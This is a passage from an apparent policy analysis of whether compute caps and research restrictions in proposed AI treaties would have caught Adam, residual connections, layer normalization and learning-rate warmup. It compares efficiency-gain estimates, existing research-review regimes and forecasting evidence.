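Neither study removed residual connections. This omission matters most for the large gain credited to the transformer, because the 2017-style transformer in the comparison already uses residual connections, layer normalization, Adam and warmup. The transformers also got deeper as they grew, from about 2 layers to 16, while the LSTM had one layer at every size because a second layer made it worse. An LSTM has an additive path through its memory, but that path runs along the text instead of up through the layers. Some of the transformer's growing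 advantage may therefore come from its ability to use more layers, which earlier experiments suggest depends on residual connections.

These results don't show how much of the 77-fold gain comes from attention and how much from the techniques that make stacked attention layers trainable. To measure the contribution of residual connections, one could train transformers of several depths, some with residual connections and some with the best known substitute, and compare the exponents. If the exponent were the same without residual connections, they would be worth a fixed factor. If it fell to the LSTM's level without them, they would be necessary for nearly all of the scale-dependent gain.

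Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that RMSNorm, learning-rate schedules and other changes saved little compute but "substantially improved training stability, convergence reliability, or extrapolation capabilities". A measure based on successful runs can't capture these improvements.

### How a technique can be essential and still show a small gain

A compute-equivalent gain depends on what takes the technique's place. Converting some of the earlier results into gains makes this clear:

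| Technique | What replaces it | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Signum | 1.3 |
| Adam | SGD with small batches | 1.7 |
| Adam | SGD with large batches and two kinds of cap | 2, very roughly |
| Residual connections and normalization | Specially prepared attention layers | 5 |
| Warmup | Nothing, in a pre-norm transformer | 1 |
| Warmup | Nothing, in a post-norm transformer | No value, because training fails |

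If no amount of extra training would make up for leaving out warmup in the last row, warmup's compute-equivalent gain there is not finite. Yet its gain is only about 1 once the normalization is moved. Kaiming He's plain 34-layer network had a similar problem, since tripling its training did not eliminate the degradation.

A technique with good substitutes should therefore show only a small gain, even if every large model needs some method of that kind. Large models seem to need a way of evening out step sizes. Adam provides one, but so does Signum, and comparing the two measures only the difference between them. A gain of 1.3 is a reasonable estimate of what the field would have lost if it had had Signum but not Adam, but a bad estimate of what it would have lost with neither.

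A second problem is that researchers can calculate a gain only at a loss both versions reach, so the weaker version limits how low the target can be. Gundlach's team had to use a loss of 5.3 for this reason. If a technique matters mainly because it lets training continue to much lower losses, a comparison at that level will miss most of its value.

A technique's reliability can matter more than its measured compute savings. Suppose two recipes reach the same loss with the same compute whenever training succeeds, so the measured gain is 1. If one fails in three out of four full-size runs, a developer will need four attempts on average to get a successful run with it. The reliable recipe then cuts the expected compute by up to a factor of four, but a table of compute-equivalent gains would show no gain.

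These arguments mean that a gain of 1.67 or 1.87 is weak evidence that a technique was replaceable, but they do not show that any of the four was irreplaceable. The results of removing a technique altogether are stronger evidence on that question.

### Finding new methods under a compute cap

The cost of developing a technique bears on a different question, which is whether a cap on compute would have prevented people from finding it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Scher and colleagues. Original Adam, layer normalization, residual connections and warmup have no entries of their own, but some close relatives do:

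| Method | Compute for all the paper's experiments |
|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.76 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| The transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| RMSNorm | 1.37 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The proposed treaty would start monitoring a single training run at 10²² FLOP. All the AdamW experiments together used less than 1/500 of that amount, and the RMSNorm experiments used about 1/70. Of the 36 projects in the full list, 24 used less than 10²² FLOP in total, and none reached 10²⁴.

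Barnett found that about half of the methods would have fitted within much tighter limits, either the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow this kind of research dramatically. The estimates leave out failed experiments and the later work that showed a method still helped in large models, so establishing a technique took more compute than estimated. However, a cap would have given researchers a reason to run smaller experiments.

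His count gives every method equal weight. Combined with the estimates from Gundlach's team, it looks worse for a regulator, because the transformer, by far the most valuable method on the list, was also among those that took the least compute to develop. But its value depended on how much compute people later used with it, and a cap would have limited that compute directly.

Tillman developed this point in August 2026 in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. Tillman reasons that if the biggest gains appear only as compute grows, estimates such as Ho and colleagues' overstate how fast methods would improve under a fixed cap on compute, and regulators would have less need to restrict research. Using figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper, Tillman compares a 21,400-fold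 efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025, with compute growing as it actually did, to a 155-fold gain with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second.

The difference would matter for the proposed cap, because with a doubling time of 13 months, it would take about seven years, instead of a little over four, for a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today to fit under 10²⁴. Even the slower rate may be too fast, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, and developers can't make that change twice. The paper's current version roughly halves the total for 2023, which would change the numbers, but it supports the same argument.

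Sanderson and colleagues draw a different lesson from similar evidence. They found that layer normalization and two other methods that work at small scale together gave a 3.5-fold gain in their smaller model and a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one, and they argue that oversight has to cover research as well as hardware. The disagreement is largely about how often such methods turn up. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a single 3.5-fold gain would make a cap fail about a year sooner, while a new gain of that size every year would defeat the cap about as quickly as Scher and colleagues fear.

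Tillman's second conclusion concerns plans that would let compute grow while restricting research. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would raise the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. Forethought expects research limits to work badly under such plans, because scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as compute increases. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, and someone would probably find it.

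The history of residual connections fits this reasoning fairly well. Once researchers had the computing power to train networks with dozens of layers, they ran into degradation, and two groups published methods for avoiding it within seven months of each other in 2015. Adam fits less well, because it was useful on small models from the start, so researchers didn't need more compute to notice it.

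The argument also depends on knowing which methods are scale-dependent, and researchers have already revised their view of one. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models as a fixed gain of 2. Tillman cites two later studies, one that put the gain at 7 with 10²² FLOP and another that put it at 20 with 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the gain rises with compute. Their estimates differ, but if either is right, mixture-of-experts models looked like a modest fixed saving when they were one of the more important changes of the period.

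## How existing research reviews treat work of this kind

Conferences, companies and governments screen research for harm or strategic value. Reviewers usually consider what someone could foreseeably do with a particular piece of work. This is hard to judge for a general-purpose method such as an optimizer, which people can use to train almost any model.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering harms as well as benefits. Authors could write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application, so papers on training techniques were nearly exempt.

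Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined all 1,898 accepted papers and counted how many authors had opted out:

| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Average statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,898 | 10% | 169 words |
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 words |

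The optimization figure is only a rough guide to papers like Adam, because authors chose their own category and could have filed a new optimizer under deep learning or algorithms.

Three-quarters of the optimization papers did include an impact statement of some kind. *AdaBelief Optimizer* (2020) introduced a variant of Adam that sets its step size by how far each gradient differs from the predicted one. Its impact statement acknowledged that the method could train any model with computable gradients and so "boost the development and application of deep learning models", but concluded that the social impact depends mainly on each application rather than on the optimizer. This is reasonable, but it is equally true of almost every general method, so it would not help a reviewer tell them apart. AdaBelief's wide applicability also did not make it a standard tool for large models. OPT, Kimi K2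 and DeepSeek-V4 all used other optimizers.

The longest statement that year accompanied OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It was 4,337 words long, about 37 times the average for optimization papers, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with Adam, layer normalization, residual connections and warmup, but it is much easier to imagine people misusing a finished language model than a learning-rate schedule.

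Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 broader impact statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. In 27 of them, researchers indicated that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 30, researchers also called their work theoretical but named possible or indirect consequences. Researchers in similar positions therefore disagreed about whether they had any consequences to report.

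Efficiency came up in 90 of the 300 statements, mostly as a technical benefit. Some authors added that it would save money or energy, or give more people access to the technology. One team hoped to let researchers use volunteers' computers to train models on a scale that only large corporations could then afford. They presented this as a benefit, but it would worry a regulator who enforces a compute cap by counting chips in data centres. Another group argued that their method was unlikely to help anyone misuse AI because it improved existing capabilities without adding a radically new one. That may be true of each paper on its own, but many modest improvements can add up to a large one.

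In the conference's separate ethics review, advisers assessed 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but had raised concerns, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statement or removed problematic datasets. Unlike a problematic dataset, an optimizer contains little that an ethics adviser could object to.

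These results show what researchers volunteer about general methods when their answers have few consequences. The organizers had told authors that they would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on theirs. A full-time reviewer with the power to block a paper would presumably look more carefully. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which includes a question about whether the authors discussed negative impacts.

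### Company review of publications

Companies have a stronger reason to spot a valuable method early, since publishing it can help a competitor. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The passage quoted by Slashdot describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind reviews papers of interest to competitors more strictly and blocks some of them from publication. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company also held back work in which Google's models did worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

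These accounts come from current and former employees and don't define "strategic". Their examples suggest that managers ask whether a paper would help a competitor or cause trouble for Google.

A review that asks whether a competitor could use the work is much more likely to flag general-purpose methods than one that asks about social harm. A better optimizer poses no privacy risk, but a rival could use it within days. One DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". But the transformer's value was well known by 2025, so the remark doesn't show that a manager would recognize the next such method before anyone had scaled it up.

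A six-month embargo also gains little time. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, it falls about 1.7-fold in six months. A competitor would be that far behind only if every useful method came from DeepMind and nobody else discovered or published anything similar. But Moonshot and DeepSeek have both published detailed accounts of how they use Muon.

Later evidence about company review is mostly indirect. The leading American companies don't disclose their training methods, which is consistent with strict internal review but doesn't show what the reviewers look for.

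Company review is a poor model for a regulator because a company can keep using a method it withholds. Its models keep improving while outsiders know less about how. A regulator setting a compute cap might then underestimate what a developer could achieve under the cap.

### Dangerous experiments in the life sciences

The United States government has reviewed dual-use life-science research, meaning legitimate work that someone could misuse, under a formal policy since 2012. The original policy applied three tests in turn:

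1. Does the project use one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium?
2. Does it involve one of seven types of experiment, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment?
3. Can reviewers reasonably anticipate that it will produce knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply, with serious and wide consequences?

An experiment to make a dangerous strain of bird flu spread between mammals would meet the first two tests and probably the third. A faster way of copying DNA, developed on harmless bacteria, would fail the first, so reviewers would not consider whether it could be misused. Even if they did, the word "directly" would probably exclude it, because misusing it would also require a pathogen and a harmful plan.

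The policy has since changed several times. The Biden administration's 2024 version was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* records that the White House issued an executive order the day before to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline. It was made public on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The new policy replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

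Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the government has replaced a limited list of pathogens with a test based on the potential consequences of the research. The seven types of experiment remain almost unchanged as seven outcomes, which now apply to any biological agent capable of causing harm. Agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. Research that only might produce such an outcome goes to an independent panel. The threshold is a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

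Even without the list, a general laboratory tool usually falls outside the policy's ban on dangerous experiments. Suppose a laboratory invents a faster gene-editing method and tests it on mouse cells. The experiment involves no harmful agent and produces none of the seven outcomes. If another laboratory later proposes using the method to make a virus more contagious, the policy applies to that project. It would not help to ask whether anyone will ever use the tool in a dangerous experiment, because someone almost certainly will if the tool is popular enough.

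The policy treats software in the same way. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign institution or person on a government list of concern is involved. The project comes under review when someone proposes to make the designed agent in a laboratory. Such computational research is probably the closest parallel to an AI training technique. A similar rule for AI would leave optimizers alone and review the large training runs that use them, which is roughly what a compute cap does.

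The U.S. government relies first on researchers, who must declare in writing whether their project is covered. A committee of at least five experts at their institution assesses the risks of any project that might be covered, and the independent panel then has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered. A deliberately false declaration can lead to the loss of up to five years of federal life-science funding. If an experiment unexpectedly turns out to be prohibited, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, which works for a virus in a locked laboratory but not for a formula that has already been published.

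The system has no track record yet. The government has until 18 October 2026 to set up the panel, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. Funding for potentially dangerous experiments remains suspended under the 2025 order until the new system is working. Reason (2025) reports critics' complaints that the previous panel, responsible under the 2017 policy, reviewed only a handful of experiments, allowed almost all of them, and never saw some coronavirus research it should have reviewed.

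Biologists can describe a bad result in advance, such as a virus that infects a new species. Reviewers of AI training methods would find this harder, because most training papers aim for a lower loss, or the same loss for less compute, and that same result could worry a regulator. The biological policy also works mainly through federal funding, and the government acknowledges that it needs further legislation to stop privately funded dangerous experiments. A similar rule for AI would have missed the transformer paper from Google and the residual-network paper from Microsoft.

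### Export controls and published research

American export controls give published research even more freedom. They can restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including a foreign student in an American laboratory. But since 1985 a presidential directive has kept the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the directive as still in force. Under the directive, the government is supposed to classify federally funded university research if national security requires controlling it.

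The details are in a regulation entitled *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Researchers qualify if they meet four conditions:

- They work in science, engineering or mathematics.
- People in their field ordinarily publish and share such results widely.
- They have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons.
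- They intend to publish.

None of these conditions concerns how powerful or useful the result is. According to older BIS guidance, the *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the intention to publish is enough, even if no journal accepts the work. A preprint such as "Layer Normalization" would therefore qualify.

The exemption ends when a company decides to keep a result secret. A method that DeepMind withheld could become subject to export rules that would not apply if DeepMind published it. Whether DeepMind then needed a licence would depend on the technology, who received it and what they wanted it for. Researchers who accept a government right to block publication also lose the exemption until the restriction ends. If a body reviewing AI research had that power, it could bring a method under export law by holding back the paper.

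This exemption is weak evidence that general-purpose methods are harmless. The 1985 directive rests on the premise that open research gives the United States an advantage, which could be true even if some of the published methods later proved dangerous. Mayer Brown reports growing pressure to narrow the exemption, but most of the proposals concern who takes part in the research. For example, a bill from September 2025 would bar federal funding for fundamental research with certain Chinese universities, though researchers there could still read the resulting papers.

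Recent controls on AI have concentrated on finished models and chips. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes how the Trump administration placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, just after their release. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) sets out a rule, effective from 19 November 2026, that extends the chip controls to some data centres serving Chinese companies and removes an earlier control on model weights. Officials can identify a chip or a model and regulate the company that supplies it, but a method has no such supplier once it is in a public paper.

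Ending the exemption would do little to slow AI development in the United States, because export law mainly restricts transfers to foreigners. An American laboratory could still use any method it knew about.

### How well people predict research results

A body reviewing training methods would have to forecast which ones will matter, and there is some direct evidence on how well people can do this. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters descriptions of two research ideas and asked which had performed better. Each pair came from a single paper, so both ideas had faced the same tests. The winner was the idea that did better on most of the paper's three or more benchmarks.

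They recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, and took the majority vote of a topic's five researchers on each pair of ideas. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it consult published papers. Every test pair included at least one idea from after the model's training data ended.

| Forecaster | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 language-processing pairs | 48.9% |
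| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | The same 45 pairs | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | The same 45 pairs | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned system | All 1,585 test pairs | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 33 pairs with an unpublished idea | 63.6% |

The experts got 22 of the 45 pairs right, no better than chance, and the system got 29. The standard models, without fine-tuning, did about as badly as the experts. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34 to 63 per cent by the usual margin of error. The result for unpublished ideas, 21 out of 33, could also have come from guessing. The 77 per cent on the full test is much stronger evidence that some research results are predictable.

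The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each judgement, whereas a review panel could take weeks. But more time might not stop them from mistakenly favouring complex ideas. When Jiaxin Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had failed, the experts often chose it anyway. Reviewers with the same habit would tend to underrate a technique as simple as warmup.

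Other researchers are trying to train smaller forecasters. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes using public leaderboard results to fine-tune 8-billion-parameter models to pick the winner of similar pairs.

Predicting a benchmark result is easier than predicting whether a method will help people build much larger models, because the benchmark already exists and an experiment can settle the question. A training method's importance depends on later inventions, how much compute people go on to use and which substitutes appear. A forecaster in 2014 could have correctly predicted that Adam would match AdaGrad on film reviews without learning anything about the transformer, which did not yet exist. A method can also look much worse in a small model than in a larger one, as sparse attention did in Sanderson and colleagues' tests.

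A regulator also faces much worse odds than a forecaster choosing between two ideas, because few methods become important. Suppose that 1,000 papers on training methods appear in a year, that five of them will matter greatly for large models, and that a reviewer correctly judges 77 per cent of those five and 77 per cent of the rest. That accuracy is generous, since the question is much harder. The reviewer would flag about four of the five important papers and about 229 of the other 995, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about four of the 995.

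## Classifying the four contributions under proposed rules

Several groups have drafted rules that would restrict research on AI training methods. Small differences in the wording of these rules determine whether a reviewer would have blocked Adam, residual connections, layer normalization and warmup.

### What the drafts cover

The broadest restrictions are in a model treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* lists five kinds of Restricted Research:

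- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
- distributed or decentralized training, and training methods designed for widely available hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

An international agency would sort all Restricted Research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled Research and open it to the agency's reviewers. They would have to prevent Banned Research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. The article contains no criterion for telling the classes apart. The agency's Research Controls division would decide where one class ends and the other begins, and it could later change that boundary or the list of Restricted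 Research.

The article does not forbid researchers from publishing Controlled Research. If the agency had put Adam in that class in December 2014, its reviewers would have read the paper, but everyone else could have read it too, and only a ban would have kept the method from spreading.

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is narrower. Scher and colleagues would restrict a better method of training general-purpose AI systems only if it would "significantly increase" their capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop them. They would restrict distributed training only if it let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities or evade the compute limits. They would encourage work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as it did not advance general abilities.

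In their notes on the same article, they call for a much broader ban, covering any work that could raise AI capabilities or make training more efficient. A reviewer would restrict nearly every paper on training methods under the notes, but let most of them through under the article. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement keeps the article's wording, so MIRI presumably intends the narrower version.

An earlier draft treaty, built around a worldwide cap on compute, defines an "algorithmic improvement" as any advance that reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that makes AI more capable. All four techniques fit this definition, but none of the treaty's articles restricts such improvements. Instead, the member countries would review the compute limits at least once a year. If a new optimizer made training 1.67 times as efficient, they could lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP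 to 6 × 10²³ without restricting the paper that introduced it.

That approach spares officials from judging research, but the limit has to keep falling. If methods improve threefold a year, it would drop from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP in a little over six years. Regulators would then have to prohibit training runs that now only just meet that draft's minimum size for regulation.

*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends openness rather than secrecy. It proposes a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The plan still tries to slow algorithmic progress. Governments would steer developers so that most improvement came from larger training runs, and if they saw a line of research they disliked, they could agree to ban it.

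The plan would also push companies away from methods that spread easily, such as new architectures and better optimizers, and towards those that don't, such as methods that help only with a lot of compute. Adam takes a few lines of arithmetic, so it would be among the kinds of progress the plan favors least. Residual connections are harder to classify. Anyone can copy the formula y = F(x) + x, but its benefit grows with depth, so a secret project with few chips would gain less from it.

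*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains why the plan doesn't try to stop such progress altogether. Measures that impose little burden could slow it, but stopping it could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. The plan therefore assumes that better chips and algorithms will limit the time available, and aims to achieve the deal's purpose within a decade or two.

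### Five tests and their verdicts

The drafts don't explain how a reviewer should decide whether a particular paper would make models more capable. Five tests cover the main possibilities:

- **Stated purpose:** restrict the work if the researchers present it as a step towards more general or more powerful AI.
- **Measured gain:** restrict it if their own results show at least a threefold saving in compute, which is about a year of average progress by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use.
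- **Subject list:** restrict it if the topic is on the list.
- **Novelty:** keep any method out of large training runs until it is on an approved list.
- **Review after adoption:** wait until a leading model uses the method, then decide.

A reviewer could have applied four of these tests when each technique appeared. For warmup, the table uses the June 2017 paper by Goyal and colleagues.

| Test | Adam, 2014 | Residual connections, 2015 | Layer normalization, 2016 | Warmup, 2017 |
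|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Measured gain | Allow | Unclear | Allow | Allow |
| Subject list, book's wording | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Subject list, MIRI's article | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Novelty | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Unclear |
| Review after adoption | Restrict, 5 years late | Restrict, 4 years late | Restrict, 4 years late | Restrict, 3 years late |

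**Stated purpose** is the easiest test to apply and the least useful. Kingma and Ba wanted a practical optimizer, Kaiming He's team wanted better image recognition, and Ba and colleagues wanted recurrent networks to train faster. A reviewer who asked instead what anyone could reasonably anticipate would have reached the same verdicts. The remark most likely to worry a reviewer was Goyal and colleagues' "Scale matters", which introduced a method that saved no computation. Researchers who knew about such a rule could also leave out the sentence about scale.

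Three of the techniques are easy to classify by **measured gain**. Adam's advantage on photographs was marginal, layer normalization's best reported saving was about 1.67-fold, and Goyal and colleagues' total processor time rose slightly. A reviewer could have defended either verdict on residual connections, because the gain depends on the comparison. Against VGG-16, the 34-layer residual network cut the computation per image 4.25-fold, but most of that saving came from a leaner design that the plain 34-layer network shared. Comparing the residual network with the plain one gives no ratio, because the plain network never reached the same accuracy.

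The classification also depends on the threshold, and Scher and colleagues don't define "dramatically". They give the transformer as an example of a dangerous jump and cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, far less than Gundlach and colleagues later estimated. Residual connections would pass with a fivefold threshold on either comparison that yields a number, while layer normalization would fail with a threshold of 1.5.

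Even a high threshold would have blocked the original transformer paper, since its own figures implied a saving of at least 23-fold. Reviewers classify papers or projects, and a single paper may contain several techniques of very different importance, so the paper's warmup formula would have been blocked too. Blocking the paper would not have contained warmup, however, because Goyal and colleagues published their version in the same month.

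The subject list in the book's treaty covers all four techniques, since each improved the training of leading networks of its day. It also covers warmup for a second reason, because Goyal and colleagues spread their training over 256 processors. All four are allowed under the rules in MIRI's article, but largely because of when they appeared. The article's rule on training methods concerns general-purpose AI systems, and a reviewer between 2014 and 2017 would have seen digit classifiers, photograph classifiers and translation systems. Researchers now test most new optimizers on small language models, so a reviewer would at least have to ask whether the effect of a new Adam was dramatic.

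A list written in 2014 would also have reflected the AI of 2014. A footnote to the treaty from If Anyone Builds It similarly points out that the development of AlphaGo, the state-of-the-art Go program of 2016, does not fit neatly into today's division between pre-training, post-training and running the finished model.

**Novelty** comes from the MIRI agreement, which would allow monitored training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to submit their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to check that the run uses only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

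This test requires a definition of a new method, though not a forecast. Warmup uses an existing optimizer and changes the learning rate from step to step, so if SGD were on the approved list at any learning rate, warmup would be allowed automatically. Adam is RMSProp with a different form of momentum and a bias correction, AdamW changes one line of Adam, and the pre-norm layout moves one operation. Inspectors would have to stop almost every run if they treated every changed line as a new method, but if they ignored small changes, they would allow AdamW, pre-norm and perhaps Adam.

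A whitelist also doesn't restrict small experiments. Every experiment in the four original papers would have used far less than 10²² FLOP, so the whitelist would not have delayed their publication. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²² FLOP is enough to train a model with about 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, and developers could use any method to do so. The whitelist would therefore have kept Adam out of the largest models while still allowing research on it, which may be what a regulator wants. But someone would eventually have to decide whether to add Adam to the list, and by then millions of people might be using it.

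### Counting the false alarms

A broad subject list would catch many papers on optimizers alone. In 2021 Robin Schmidt, Frank Schneider and Philipp Hennig published *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, which lists more than 100 optimizers for deep learning. They tested 15 popular ones in more than 50,000 runs, and no newer method consistently beat Adam.

Take 100 as a round number and suppose, generously, that five of them mattered for large language models. Nearly every new optimizer comes with a claim to improve training, so under the book's wording a reviewer would probably have restricted all 100:

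false alarms = 100 − 5 = 95

share of restrictions that were right = 5 / 100 = 5 per cent

If only Adam and AdamW mattered, there would have been 98 false alarms, and 2 per cent of the restrictions would have been right.

A tighter rule would have fewer false alarms but could easily miss important methods. Suppose reviewers restricted only the 20 optimizers with the largest claimed gains, and that those claims were unrelated to later importance. On average, they would catch one of the five important methods and wrongly restrict 19 others. Adam would probably not be among the 20, because its results were modest.

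Repeating the experiments would not necessarily help. When Wen, Hall and colleagues compared ten newer optimizers with a well-tuned AdamW, none was more than about 1.4 times as fast. A reviewer with a threshold of a twofold speedup would have cleared all ten, including Muon, which Moonshot and DeepSeek chose for their largest models.

The 5 per cent figure probably makes a reviewer's position in 2014 look worse than it was. By 2021 Adam was standard, and many people were publishing attempts to beat it. In 2014 there were far fewer optimizers, and two of them, AdaGrad and RMSProp, led directly to Adam, so a larger share of restrictions would have affected important work. But a reviewer would also have had to deal with papers on normalization, starting weights, network designs and learning-rate schedules.

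### Whether a refusal would only have caused delay

Each technique had a similar predecessor: RMSProp with momentum for Adam, highway networks for residual connections, weight normalization for layer normalization, and Kaiming He's cruder warmup for gradual warmup.

If a substitute is permanently less efficient, its cost converts into a delay. At the threefold yearly rate:

delay in years = log(efficiency lost) / log(3)

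Permanently losing layer normalization's 1.67-fold saving would have set the field back by a little under six months. The best transformers known without residual connections or normalization need about five times as many training steps, equivalent to a delay of about a year and a half. Both estimates are rough and could be too high or too low. Someone might have found a better substitute sooner, but the transformers without residual connections date from 2023 and were not available in 2016.

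Delays add up only when one discovery has to wait for another. The transformer used both layer normalization and residual connections, so delaying either by a year might have delayed the transformer by a year. Delaying both over the same year would have delayed it no further. If reviewers held up every paper for a year and nothing else changed, the whole field would run a year late but then progress at the same rate as before.

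The existence of substitutes is a good reason to doubt that refusing a single paper would achieve much. It is a weaker objection to restricting the whole subject, because the same rule would cover the substitutes. Under the book's wording, highway networks and residual networks would have gone to the same reviewers, and so would weight normalization and layer normalization. Research to find an alternative to a refused method would also have been restricted.

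Even under a broad rule, researchers in a country outside the treaty could have published a substitute, since these experiments needed little computing power. Someone could also have found the method while working on a permitted application. For example, Kaiming He's team developed residual connections for image recognition, which MIRI's agreement might treat as a specific application.

### Reviewing a method after it has spread

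Reviewers can avoid most of the guesswork by waiting until a method has proved useful. When OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in 2020, a reviewer could have seen that one of the largest language models used all four techniques. The delays in the last row of the table run to that date, though an alert agency could have noticed residual connections when they won awards in 2016.

By 2020 the methods were in textbooks and free software. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and that about 4.8 million have taken one popular machine-learning course. Both MIRI drafts forbid teaching or publishing Banned Research. If officials read the rule literally, a late ban on Adam would outlaw an ordinary university lecture on optimizers.

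An agency could still act against large training runs by taking Adam off the approved list, because its inspectors would see the code before approving a run. Developers would then switch to a similar optimizer such as Adafactor or Lion, so the agency would have to remove every optimizer that evens out step sizes. That would make large models much harder to train, along with every harmless model between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP that the agreement is supposed to permit.

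The United States has tried to contain useful mathematics before. Scher and colleagues cite its use of arms-export rules to hold back the private development and use of cryptography until 1996. The rules may have delayed the spread of encryption, but it is now in every web browser. Cryptography is a closer parallel to an optimizer than nuclear weapons are, because neither cryptography nor an optimizer requires rare materials.

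### Work that never becomes a paper

A review of papers would miss Muon, which first appeared as a blog post with code, and the many methods that companies keep to themselves. The two MIRI drafts avoid this problem in principle, because they restrict the research itself, whether or not anyone publishes it.

Detecting the research is harder. *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It would have each country create an agency with a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. International inspectors could interview researchers, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. The November 2025 version omits tracking whereabouts and has the United States and China conduct the interviews and supply the auditors.

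Interviewing the technical staff of the leading companies once a year would be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000 of them, based partly on the 2,708 contributors named in reports on six leading models. That would mean about 20 interviews per working day. Interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences would require about 280 a day. Officials would also need to know what to ask. In 2015, Kaiming He's team used warmup for about 400 steps to get one network started, and nobody on the team had an obvious reason to report it as a dangerous discovery.

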